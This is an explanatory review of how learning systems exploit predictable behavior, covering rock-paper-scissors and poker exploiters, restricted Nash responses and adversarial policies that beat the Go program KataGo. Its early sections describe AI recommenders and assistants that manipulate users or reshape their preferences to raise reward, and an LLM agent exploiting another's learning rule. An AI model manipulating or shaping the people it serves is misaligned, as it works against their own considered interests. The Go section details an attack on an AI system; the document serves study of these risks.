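# How learning systems exploit predictable behavior in people and other agents

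## What it means to best-respond to fixed behavior

Many computer systems adjust themselves to raise a score. When the score depends on someone else's behavior, and that behavior is regular, the adjustments tend to exploit the regularity. A poker program learns to call the player who bluffs too often. A news feed scored on clicks learns which readers click on angry headlines. The optimizer, meaning whatever makes the adjustments, may be a reinforcement learning program, which tries actions and comes to prefer those that score well. It may also be a company that runs A/B tests, showing two versions of a page to different customers and keeping the one that sells more.

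Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers study how learning systems exploit predictable behavior, but the evidence is very uneven. In a game or a laboratory, experimenters can fix one side's behavior and measure exactly what the other side gains. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial product because companies keep their recommendation systems private. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, add that a company has little reason to publish a demonstration that its product manipulates people.

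### Policies, payoffs and best responses

A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. The payoff is the number the agent collects as a result. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Each possible reply then has a definite average payoff per round:

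| Reply | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Always playing paper earns 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. This is the best response, the policy that earns the most against this opponent. Mixing in other moves lowers the average. Playing paper with probability *p* and scissors with probability *s* earns an average of 0.25(*p* − *s*) per round, which is largest when *p* is 1.

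Playing all three moves at random with equal probability earns an average of 0 against this or any other opponent. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium play guarantees a certain average payoff, called the game value, whatever the opponent does. Here the game value is 0. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measures a policy's exploitability as how far it falls short of the game value against its best response. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) measures the same quantity as what a best-responding adversary wins beyond its own game value. By either measure, exploitability is 0.25 for the rock-heavy policy and 0 for uniform random play. It is 1 for always playing paper, the policy that exploits the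 rock-heavy player, because scissors beats paper every time.

Exploitability measures the worst case, so it can mislead about skill. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one especially clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning reply, which distinguishes the two programs.

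### What can stay fixed

The average gain of 0.25 per round lasts only while the opponent keeps playing rock half the time. An agent's behavior is fixed, or "stationary" in technical terms, if its policy stays the same while another agent learns to respond to it.

The simplest candidate is an action frequency, as in the table, but a player with even frequencies can still follow a fixed conditional rule. Suppose a player repeats any move that has just won and otherwise plays at random. Over a long match, this player chooses rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, so a tally of moves doesn't reveal the rule. But after each win, the player's next move is certain, and an opponent who knows the rule can beat it for a full point. Against such an opponent, the player wins a third of the random rounds, and each of those wins leads to one certain loss, so a quarter of all rounds are certain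 losses. The exploiter averages 0.25 points per round, the same as against the rock-heavy player.

A learning rule can also be fixed, even though the moves it produces keep changing. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested this with two copies of a small language model playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An ordinary learner updated itself after every 20-round episode to raise its own score, treating the other player as an unchanging part of its environment. Two such learners ended in constant defection, each scoring 1.00 point per round. They then replaced one learner with a "shaper", which updated only after every five episodes, so its score covered several of the opponent's updates. The shaper reached 3.96 points per round and its opponent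 0.10.

During training, the shaper cut its early cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. In a control, giving an ordinary learner a fuller summary of past play did not produce the effect. The experiment establishes that a learning rule can be exploited, as sellers can exploit buyers that learn predictably. But it covers only one small model and games with two moves per player, so it provides little evidence about how large the effect would be elsewhere.

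### How a score finds a habit

A program can do all of this without representing the opponent at all. Suppose it has three buttons and no information about what they do. It keeps a running average of the score each button has earned, usually presses the one with the highest average, and occasionally tries another. Against the rock-heavy player, the averages drift toward 0 for rock, 0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors, so the program settles on paper. After only 44 rounds of paper, the expected average is two standard errors above zero. If the program keeps separate averages for each of the nine possible outcomes of the previous round, the same procedure also learns to exploit the habit of repeating a move after a win.

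Timbers and colleagues explain that once one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes a single-agent environment, and standard reinforcement learning can search for the best response. The other player's habits become part of that environment, as gravity is part of a robot simulation. The designer need not intend to exploit anyone either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical video service that is rewarded for viewing time and might steer people into a long series because those who have already watched for hours feel they should finish. The reward would count an hour of reluctant watching the same as an hour of enjoyment.

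However much behavior the optimizer observes, it cannot separate what a person wants from the biases in how they act on it without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by splitting a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions with whatever biases the person has. For any observed policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the observed policy whatever the reward function is. The same viewing log could come from someone who loves watching videos until two in the morning and plans well, or from someone who wants to sleep and plans badly.

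More data does not help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that absurd explanations, such as that a person wants nothing and merely acts, are among the simplest. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and lapses, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign of shared assumptions that nobody learned from observation alone. Designers can try to build such assumptions into a system, but a click count contains none, so an optimizer that maximizes clicks cannot distinguish serving a person's habit from exploiting it.

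### Exploiting and shaping

A system exploits a habit when it uses the habit as it is, and shapes it when it changes the habit, or the preference behind it, to get more reward later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small numerical example of shaping. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and would not want to even if he came to believe them. A system that shows him some anyway receives −100 at first, because Bob rates the material by his present preferences. The exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates the same material at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings over more than two steps will convert him. The way Bob's preferences change is another regularity of the environment that the system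 can learn and use to raise its score.

How an optimizer exploits people depends heavily on its time horizon. One that looks only at the next click can exploit a taste for sensational headlines, but it gains nothing by giving up clicks now to create a new taste. Shortening the horizon is only a partial remedy, since Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that it can bring out other incentives to influence people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also note that if a company repeatedly retrains and retunes a short-sighted system, keeping the versions that make the most money over time, this process could favor long-run influence even though no single model plans ahead.

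The same behavior can be both shaping and exploiting. The shaper in the prisoner's dilemma changed its opponent's moves, which is shaping, by taking advantage of the opponent's fixed learning rule, which is exploiting. Shaping doesn't have to hurt anyone. Garcia Segura and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they coordinate on the riskier choice. Two ordinary learners mostly got stuck on the safe choice and averaged 1.30 points each. With a shaper in the game, both players averaged 3.96.

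### When using predictability is help

A physical therapist who knows that a patient gives up easily will use that knowledge, and the patient will usually be glad of it. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) models such a patient, who gives too little weight to the future and skips exercises. The AI system earns reward when the patient reaches the rehabilitation goal, and loses reward when the patient quits or the system intervenes. It can prompt the patient to take the future more seriously or make the exercises feel less burdensome. For a very short-sighted patient who finds the exercises very unpleasant, the best plan is to intervene only one step before the goal. If an equally short-sighted patient finds them less unpleasant, the best plan is to intervene from the beginning. The system is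 best-responding to a human weakness in the full technical sense, and its reward is tied to the patient's own stated goal.

So a case is not objectionable merely because a system uses an agent's predictable behavior. Carroll, Chan and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to explain what does make a case objectionable, analyzing manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

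A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Analysts can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether any path from the system's choices to its reward runs through the person's beliefs or preferences. A system with this incentive may not act on it, because training may be too short or the data too limited. Intent is a further criterion, meant to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll, Chan and colleagues count a system as having intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective, but they concede that there is no agreed way to measure this.

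Critics doubt that the concept of intent is worth keeping. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, points out that a system's behavior as a whole may fit no coherent set of aims and still push people consistently in one direction. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes software that runs A/B tests and automatically installs the winning design. The site owner wanted sales and nobody intended to trick anyone, but the winner happens to be a dark pattern (a design that leads people to act against their own intentions). Lawyers can impute intent, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the designers' aims, the purpose of the product and the foreseeable effect as possible grounds, though foreseeable effect is closer to negligence than to intent.

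The literature disagrees most about whether manipulation must be covert. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it probably must, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Klenk's counterexample is a subscription that takes a minute to start and an afternoon to cancel. The subscriber sees what the company is doing and gives up anyway, but "coercion" is a poor description because cancelling remains possible. Klenk also objects that requiring covertness makes victims responsible for spotting the trick. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a useful proxy but warn against tying manipulation too closely to it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative chatbots, still defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward a hidden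 objective.

To say that a feed harmed someone, one needs to know how they would have fared with an alternative, which could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Which changes in a person's opinions count as harm is also politically contentious.

Two other proposals look at how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason. Klenk defines it by indifference, meaning that the influencer picks whatever means is effective, and the choice is not explained by an aim to show the person good reasons. This definition fits reward maximization very well, but it may be too broad. It could also count the simulated therapy system as manipulative, since that system picks whatever works, and a badge for finishing an exercise gives the patient little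 reason to want a healthy shoulder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Tarsney instead defines manipulation by its outcome. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice away from what they would endorse after seeing all the available relevant information and having enough time to think. This can be extended into a workable test for exploitation: the optimizer gains, and the person loses by their own considered standard. The test requires neither intent nor secrecy. The therapy system counts as help, and the subscription trap counts as exploitation even though it operates in plain sight. The rock-heavy player is also exploited, but harmlessly, because both players agreed to try to beat each other.

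Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single language model this way, by comparing people's ordinary choices with their informed and unhurried ones, would take at least thousands of hours of human work. Shaping is a deeper problem because it can change the standard itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximize her later satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging, and Alice ends up eating badly but truly content. The earlier Alice might be horrified, and the test has no settled answer when the earlier and later person disagree. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and found that each either risked rewarding unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

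## Programs that beat people at rock-paper-scissors and poker

In rock-paper-scissors and poker, the score shows who lost, so nobody has to decide whose preferences should count. Researchers can also play hundreds of rounds against one opponent and measure how much a habit lowers a player's score. Players of either game could protect themselves by following an equilibrium policy. In rock-paper-scissors this only means choosing at random, but people find that hard. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026), which draws on 108 matches of 300 rounds between people, notes that people's sequences of moves are not perfectly random.

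### Predicting the next move

A Markov model predicts a player's next move from only the last few moves. The simplest version uses just the last one, counting what the player did after each rock, paper and scissors. Suppose a player has followed rock with paper 12 times, with rock 5 times and with scissors 3 times. The model then estimates the chances of each move after the next rock at 60%, 25% and 15%. Scissors is the best reply, worth 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 points on average, so the program plays scissors whenever the player has just played rock.

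A model with a longer memory can detect habits that this one misses, such as changing moves after two rocks in a row, but it needs more data. There are 9 possible sequences of two moves and 243 of five. Over 300 rounds, each five-move sequence occurs only slightly more than once on average, so many of a five-move model's predictions are close to guesses.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, avoided choosing a single memory length by combining five Markov models, with memories of one to five moves, in a "multi-AI" program. Each round, every model picks a move, and the program plays the pick of the model that has scored best over the last five rounds. It scores all the models' picks, including those it didn't play. In one of their examples, the one-move model leads the four-move model by 2 points to 0 overall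 but trails it by 0 to 3 over the last five rounds, so the program plays the four-move model's pick. The short window helps the program adapt when a player changes tactics, but it also lets luck influence which model the program uses.

The program played against 52 students at Zhejiang University. Each student played 300 rounds for money and knew that the opponent was a program. The program finished ahead of more than 95% of them, whereas one playing at random would have finished ahead of about half. In its most lopsided match, it won 198 rounds and lost 47.

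The students slightly favored rock, choosing it about 107 times per match, compared with 97 for scissors. But always playing paper would have earned only about 10 points per match from that preference, and the five-model program averaged 37. Most of its points must have come from the order in which people played their moves.

The benefit of combining models is less clear. Forty-one students faced the five-model version and 11 faced a version with ten models and a ten-round window, and the average scores were almost the same. For the 11, Wang and colleagues report what each model would have scored alone against the same moves. The four-move model would have averaged 48 and finished ahead of all 11 players, while the combination averaged 36. This comparison somewhat favors the four-move model, because the students were reacting to the combination's moves and might have played differently against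 that model alone. No one could have known beforehand that a memory of four moves would do best on average, and the best length for individual players ranged from one move to ten.

### Which habits people can notice and break

People who notice a habit in their own play can drop it, or even use it as bait. *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) tested whether people do this, using eight bots. Each bot tracked one kind of regularity in the human player's moves and played the move that would beat the player's most likely next one. The analysis covered 192 undergraduates, who each played 300 rounds without knowing anything about their opponent's strategy.

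The two simplest bots each kept only three counts. One counted how often the player repeated a move, switched to the move that beats it, or switched to the move that loses to it. Most people beat these bots, with 17 of 21 players finishing ahead of one and 22 of 26 finishing ahead of the other. A bot that always plays the best response to a simple tally is itself predictable, and the players learned to anticipate its moves.

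The most complex bots kept 27 counts, such as what the player did after each combination of their last two moves. Only 8 of 46 people at least broke even against the two most successful of these bots. People had shown the same habits in earlier matches against each other, and the more strongly they had shown a habit there, the more the bots earned from it, with a correlation of 0.96.

People have similar trouble with patterns in an opponent's play. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) analyzed matches in which 218 people each played 300 rounds against a bot that followed a set rule 90% of the time. When the bot's move depended only on its own or the player's previous move, people won 58% to 67% of rounds, compared with 33% by chance. When the rule depended on whether the bot had just won, lost or tied, they won about 40%. When the rule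 combined the bot's last result with its last change of move, they won 34%, no better than chance.

Cross and colleagues built an agent from a language model to find out where people get stuck. The agent proposes explanations of the opponent's play in words, checks them against later moves and acts on the best one. It succeeded and failed against mostly the same bots as people. When Cross and colleagues gave it the true rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots. Letting it consider more explanations at once barely helped. A hint to watch whether the bot's changes of move depended on the previous round's result raised its win rates against the two result-based bots to 67% and 72%.

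The agent's main difficulty is thinking of the right explanation. This may also be true of people, but nobody tested the hints on them, and the agent is an imperfect model of people. Its main version failed against a bot that copied the player's previous move, although people beat that bot easily.

*Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024) reports the original experiments behind this analysis. People could spot simple move-to-move patterns in an opponent's play and change them in their own, but they had trouble with more complicated patterns in both. This gives a program many opportunities to exploit people, since it can easily keep 27 counts.

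### Winning without seeing the payoffs

The programs above started with the rules of the game. Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, prove that a player can sometimes win without knowing the rules. Their learner starts without knowing which move beats which, and it sees the opponent's moves but never learns who won a round. The opponent knows the game perfectly but chooses moves by a biased, deterministic rule. The result requires a symmetric game with only wins, losses and ties, in which every move beats at least one move and loses to at least one.

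One of their biased opponents always plays the move that would have won the previous round, as if tomorrow will be exactly like today. Call the three moves A, B and C. The learner tries each once, repeats any one of them, and watches the replies:

| Round | Learner | Opponent | What the learner gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Nothing yet |
| 2 | B | B | B beats A |
| 3 | C | C | C beats B |
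| 4 | A | A | A beats C |
| 5 | C | B | A win |
| 6 | B | A | A win |
| 7 | A | C | A win |

In round 2 the opponent plays B to counter the learner's A, which reveals that B beats A. By the end of round 4 the learner has learned which move beats which. It can also predict the opponent's next move. After playing A, it can expect B and answer with C. In a game with *n* moves, the learner wins every round after the first *n* + 1.

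Blum and Dutz do the same for other biases. An opponent who believes in the gambler's fallacy thinks the move the learner has played least is overdue, and plays the move that beats it. The learner keeps one move its least played, so it can predict the opponent's response and beat it every time. With three moves, it wins every round from the ninth onward. Another opponent repeats a move after winning and goes to the next move in a fixed order after a loss or tie. Against this opponent, the learner wins all but at most 13 rounds, however long the match. Earlier experiments found that people roughly follow this second opponent's rule.

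But predictability alone isn't enough for a learner to win. An opponent who always plays the same move is completely predictable, but their play never shows which move beats it. The learner also has to know something about which bias it faces. In a three-move game, an opponent who always plays the move that beats the last one looks identical to an opponent who always plays the move that loses to it in a game with wins and losses reversed. A reply that beats one of these opponents loses to the other, so no learner can guarantee an average score above zero against both. The proofs also cover only opponents who never randomize, and people randomize at least a little. Blum and Dutz leave random strategies to future work and did not test any of this on human players.

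### The danger of a pure best response

Always playing paper earns 0.25 per round against the player who chooses rock half the time. If that player switches to scissors, always playing paper loses 1 per round, so one round of scissors cancels the average gain from four rounds. An opponent can make this kind of switch deliberately. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a poker player who starts extremely cautious, waits until the opponent is likely to be exploiting the caution, and then turns aggressive.

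The exploiter can limit its losses by playing the best response only some of the time. Suppose it flips a fair coin each round, playing paper on heads and a uniformly random move on tails. On average, it earns 0.125 per round against the rock-heavy habit and loses at most 0.5, which happens if the opponent always plays scissors.

In some games, no hedge against a wrong prediction can do better than this kind of compromise. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) prove this for matching pennies in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*. In that game, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Suppose the first player follows a prediction with probability λ and otherwise plays at random, against an opponent who always shows heads. If the prediction is correct, the first player earns λ on average, which is 1 − λ short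 of the full point available. If the prediction is wrong, the first player earns −λ, which is 1 + λ short. The two shortfalls add up to 2 whatever λ is, and no other strategy can bring the sum of its worst-case shortfalls with correct and wrong predictions below 2.

Rock-paper-scissors is more forgiving. The random half of the coin-flip policy includes some scissors, the worst reply to someone who favors rock. An exploiter who plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third avoids scissors altogether, and the rock guards against the one move that beats paper:

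| Policy | Average against the rock-heavy player | Worst average against anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between paper and uniform random | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| Two-thirds paper, one-third rock | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

Never playing scissors earns more than the coin flip and risks less. The practical problem is finding such policies in games too large to solve by hand.

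### Restricted Nash response in poker

As Li and Huang point out, the programs that beat top poker professionals relied on approximate equilibrium play, which secures the value of the game but wins less than it could against a flawed opponent. These programs did not mainly look for their opponents' habits. Researchers who wanted to win more from flawed opponents needed a way to limit losses if they had misjudged an opponent.

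McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed that an exploiter first set a maximum loss, then pick the most profitable policy within that limit. But the computation was impractical for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a more practical method, which they called the restricted Nash response.

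The exploiter starts with a model of the opponent and a number *p* between 0 and 1. It assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the exploiter. In practice, the program adds a coin toss to the start of the game to decide which way the opponent plays. The exploiter cannot see the result, so it needs a single policy for both cases, which an ordinary equilibrium solver can find.

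The result is equilibrium play when *p* is 0 and a pure best response when *p* is 1. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the exploiter ignores the habit and plays uniformly at random as long as *p* is below 2/3, because it assumes that an opponent who isn't following the habit plays to beat it as badly as possible. Between 2/3 and 8/9 it plays two-thirds paper and one-third rock, and above 8/9 it always plays paper. Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response earns at least as much against the model as any policy that is no more exploitable, so choosing *p* amounts to choosing a maximum loss.

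The method was tested in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Each opponent model was typically built by counting what the opponent did in each type of situation over 5 million hands. Winnings were measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750.

Pure best responses did very poorly against opponents they weren't built to beat. One of the test opponents, A60, was an earlier, failed attempt to build an exploitative program. The best response to A60 won 2,170 per hand from it but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other seven programs. The best responses to six other programs all lost to A60, even though A60 was a weak player that lost to an approximate equilibrium program by 93.

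Johanson and colleagues computed restricted responses, choosing *p* so that each could lose only about 100 per hand in their simplified version of the game. The restricted response for A60 won 582 from its target and lost at most 45 to any other opponent. Compared with the pure best response, it gave up almost three-quarters of the winnings but avoided over nine-tenths of the worst loss. The restricted response for PsOpti4, a much stronger program, gave up a smaller share of the winnings. It won 85 from its target instead of 137 and beat five of the other seven programs, all of which had beaten the pure best response.

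Other programs chose among four such counter-strategies during a match. Against two competition programs that played no part in the training, the version with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while the version with pure best responses did badly. So the restricted responses exploited some weaknesses that different programs share. All the opponents in these tests were programs, though, and few people would play 5 million hands to provide data for a model.

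Later work made the method faster and extended it to larger games. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2011), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, sped up learning by sampling parts of the game instead of going through all of it. Programs for very large games look only a few moves ahead, and earlier versions assumed the opponent would play perfectly after that point. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, accounted for the opponent's known weaknesses beyond that point too, and more than doubled the winnings against opponents who make their mistakes late.

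In another approach, by Ganzfried and Sandholm, the exploiter tracks its profit from the opponent's mistakes and risks at most that amount, as Milec and colleagues summarize it. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes how the algorithms keep a running total of these "gifts". In expectation, the exploiter never does worse than the value of the game. Rock-paper-scissors offers no gifts to risk, because uniform random play earns nothing from any habit. In poker, a program can profit from mistakes without trying to exploit them, and A60 lost 93 per hand to one that made no such attempt.

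### Exploiting within a loss budget

A fixed *p* sets in advance how much the exploiter relies on its model. In July 2026, Li and Huang published a version that adjusts *p* during play. The program starts with equilibrium play and records how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations. It keeps a confidence interval around each frequency that remains valid however often the program checks it. It treats a difference from the equilibrium frequency as a habit only when the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points away, and it then assumes the smallest difference that fits the data. Under their statistical assumptions, the chance of any false alarm during a match is at most 5%.

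At set points in the match, the program computes restricted responses to this cautious model and considers raising or lowering *p*. Before using a new policy, it calculates exactly how much a best-responding opponent could win against that policy, and discards the policy if that amount exceeds a budget. Because this check doesn't use the opponent model, the program may win less if the model is wrong, but its expected loss still stays within the budget, apart from a small numerical error.

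Li and Huang's main test was Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, with 24 scripted opponents, 800 hands per match and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The table gives the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match, and the most that any policy used could have lost:

| Method | Gain (chips per hand) | Largest possible loss (chips per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted *p* with a budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |
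| Fixed *p* of 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Best response half the time, equilibrium play otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Li and Huang emphasize a different comparison, with an all-or-nothing rule that tests a suspected weakness on a tenth of hands and switches to a full best response only after the tests have made money. That rule gained 0.034, and the new method gained 6.2 times as much. But a fixed *p* of 0.5 achieved most of the new method's gain, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the restricted response. The new method mainly adds a guarantee of staying within the budget. The fixed *p* of 0.5 also stayed within the budget here, but without a guarantee, and a fixed *p* of 0.7 exceeded the limit in another test. Mixing in the best response half the time, much like the coin flip in rock-paper-scissors, earned slightly more but could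 have lost almost 14 times the budget.

The budget also limited the program's losses against an opponent that faked a habit and then punished the program for responding to it. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand to this trick, and 1.25 when Li and Huang removed the budget.

The method is slow to detect small habits. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time where equilibrium play would take it 10% of the time, the program needs about a thousand observations to confirm the difference, and an 800-hand match provides only tens of them for each type of situation. Of 12 opponents who made small mistakes throughout the game, the program exploited one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. The exact loss check also requires going through the entire game, which is possible in Leduc hold'em but not in full-size poker.

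In all of this work, "safe" means safe for the exploiter. The budget limits the program's losses, but nothing in the calculation limits its opponents' losses. Because one side's gain in this game is the other's loss, the opponents lost the 0.209 chips per hand that the program won. If anything, a guarantee against large losses makes exploitation more attractive, since the risk of such losses is the main reason to stick to equilibrium play.

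Any benefit to the target is a side effect of the exploiter's caution. A60 lost 582 per hand instead of 2,170 because the exploiter was guarding against other ways its opponent might play. An exploiter that expects no change in its opponent's play can set *p* close to 1 and take nearly everything, and the students who couldn't break their more complex habits against Brockbank and Vul's bots would be easy targets for it.

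## Weak players trained to beat superhuman Go programs

The poker program A60 was a weak player, so a best response could, unsurprisingly, win so much from it. Go is a harder test because the best programs are far stronger than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their best attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it loses to human amateurs.

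Such an attacker is an adversarial policy, meaning one trained to beat a particular opponent. It may be weak against everyone else. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies against simulated humanoid robots. Unlike KataGo, those robots performed below human level, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses.

### How KataGo learns

KataGo's neural network estimates from a board position how promising each move is and how likely the player is to win. Before moving, the program also runs a tree search. It follows likely lines of play, evaluates the position at the end of each, and uses the results to compare the available moves. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program evaluates per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version of KataGo plays like a weak professional with no search and is superhuman beyond 128 visits.

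KataGo's network learned from millions of games that the program played against itself (self-play). Training adjusted the network to bring its move estimates closer to the moves the search had chosen and its win estimates closer to the actual results. The program is stronger with search than the network is alone, so the network was always learning from a slightly better player.

Idealized forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and a program that plays only itself learns mainly about the positions its own style of play produces.

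### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained the attackers by a method they call victim-play. A new network plays repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and trains only on its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. Since KataGo doesn't change, the attacker is searching for a best response to it.

The attacker also uses tree search, but it predicts its opponent's replies differently. An ordinary program assumes its opponent would play the moves it would play itself. The attacker's search instead queries KataGo's network at each of KataGo's turns and continues with the move the network returns. This requires access to the network's outputs but not to its internal weights. Because these are the moves KataGo would make without searching, the attacker somewhat underestimates KataGo's strength. Running KataGo's full search at each of those turns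 would be more accurate, but it would multiply the computation by KataGo's search budget.

A network that starts with random moves loses nearly every game against a strong opponent and learns little about how to win. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents, drawn from the snapshots that KataGo's developers have published from throughout its training. The attacker started against an early, weak snapshot and moved on to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest snapshot, the researchers increased KataGo's search step by step, up to 131,072 visits per move.

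This procedure does not limit how badly the attacker can do against other players. It would correspond to setting *p* to 1 in the restricted Nash response from poker.

### Ending the game too early

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The computer rules KataGo trained on don't include this step, and an area a player has surrounded generally counts only if it contains no enemy stones.

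The first attacker walls off one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board. If play continued, KataGo could capture the scattered stones. But KataGo passes, and the game ends when the attacker passes too. The scattered stones keep KataGo's much larger area from counting as territory, so the attacker wins with its corner.

This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues examined 250 games, and KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After KataGo's last stone, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by 135 points on average, but its next move, a pass, lost the game by an average of 86 points.

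Some observers suspected a technicality, since a person might also pass in such a position and expect to win under human rules. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Still, the attack is easy to stop. It fails once KataGo uses 32 visits per move. The attacker also lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched not to pass while it has legal moves outside its own secure territory.

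The patch created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. Another attacker learned to set up these standoffs against the patched program, but the same attacker lost to the unpatched one.

### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point that touches it. The attacker first places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. It then loses so many stones at once that it loses the game.

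In one game the researchers analyzed, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker began the inner group on move 20 and the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring just before move 189, with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. In a typical loss, the network's estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

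The attacker used 600 visits per move. Wang and colleagues tested it against much larger search budgets:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million, unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, unpatched | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the last figure could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. Searching 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so search is not a practical defense. The attacker also learned to set deeper traps. When an earlier version beat KataGo at 1,600 visits, it captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. When the final version beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo 1 billion visits to find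 a winning move in each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it chose a losing move every time.

Training this attacker took the equivalent of running one data-center graphics processor for about six years, which is 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker played about a million games during training. An earlier version that took 7.6% of KataGo's training computing power already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

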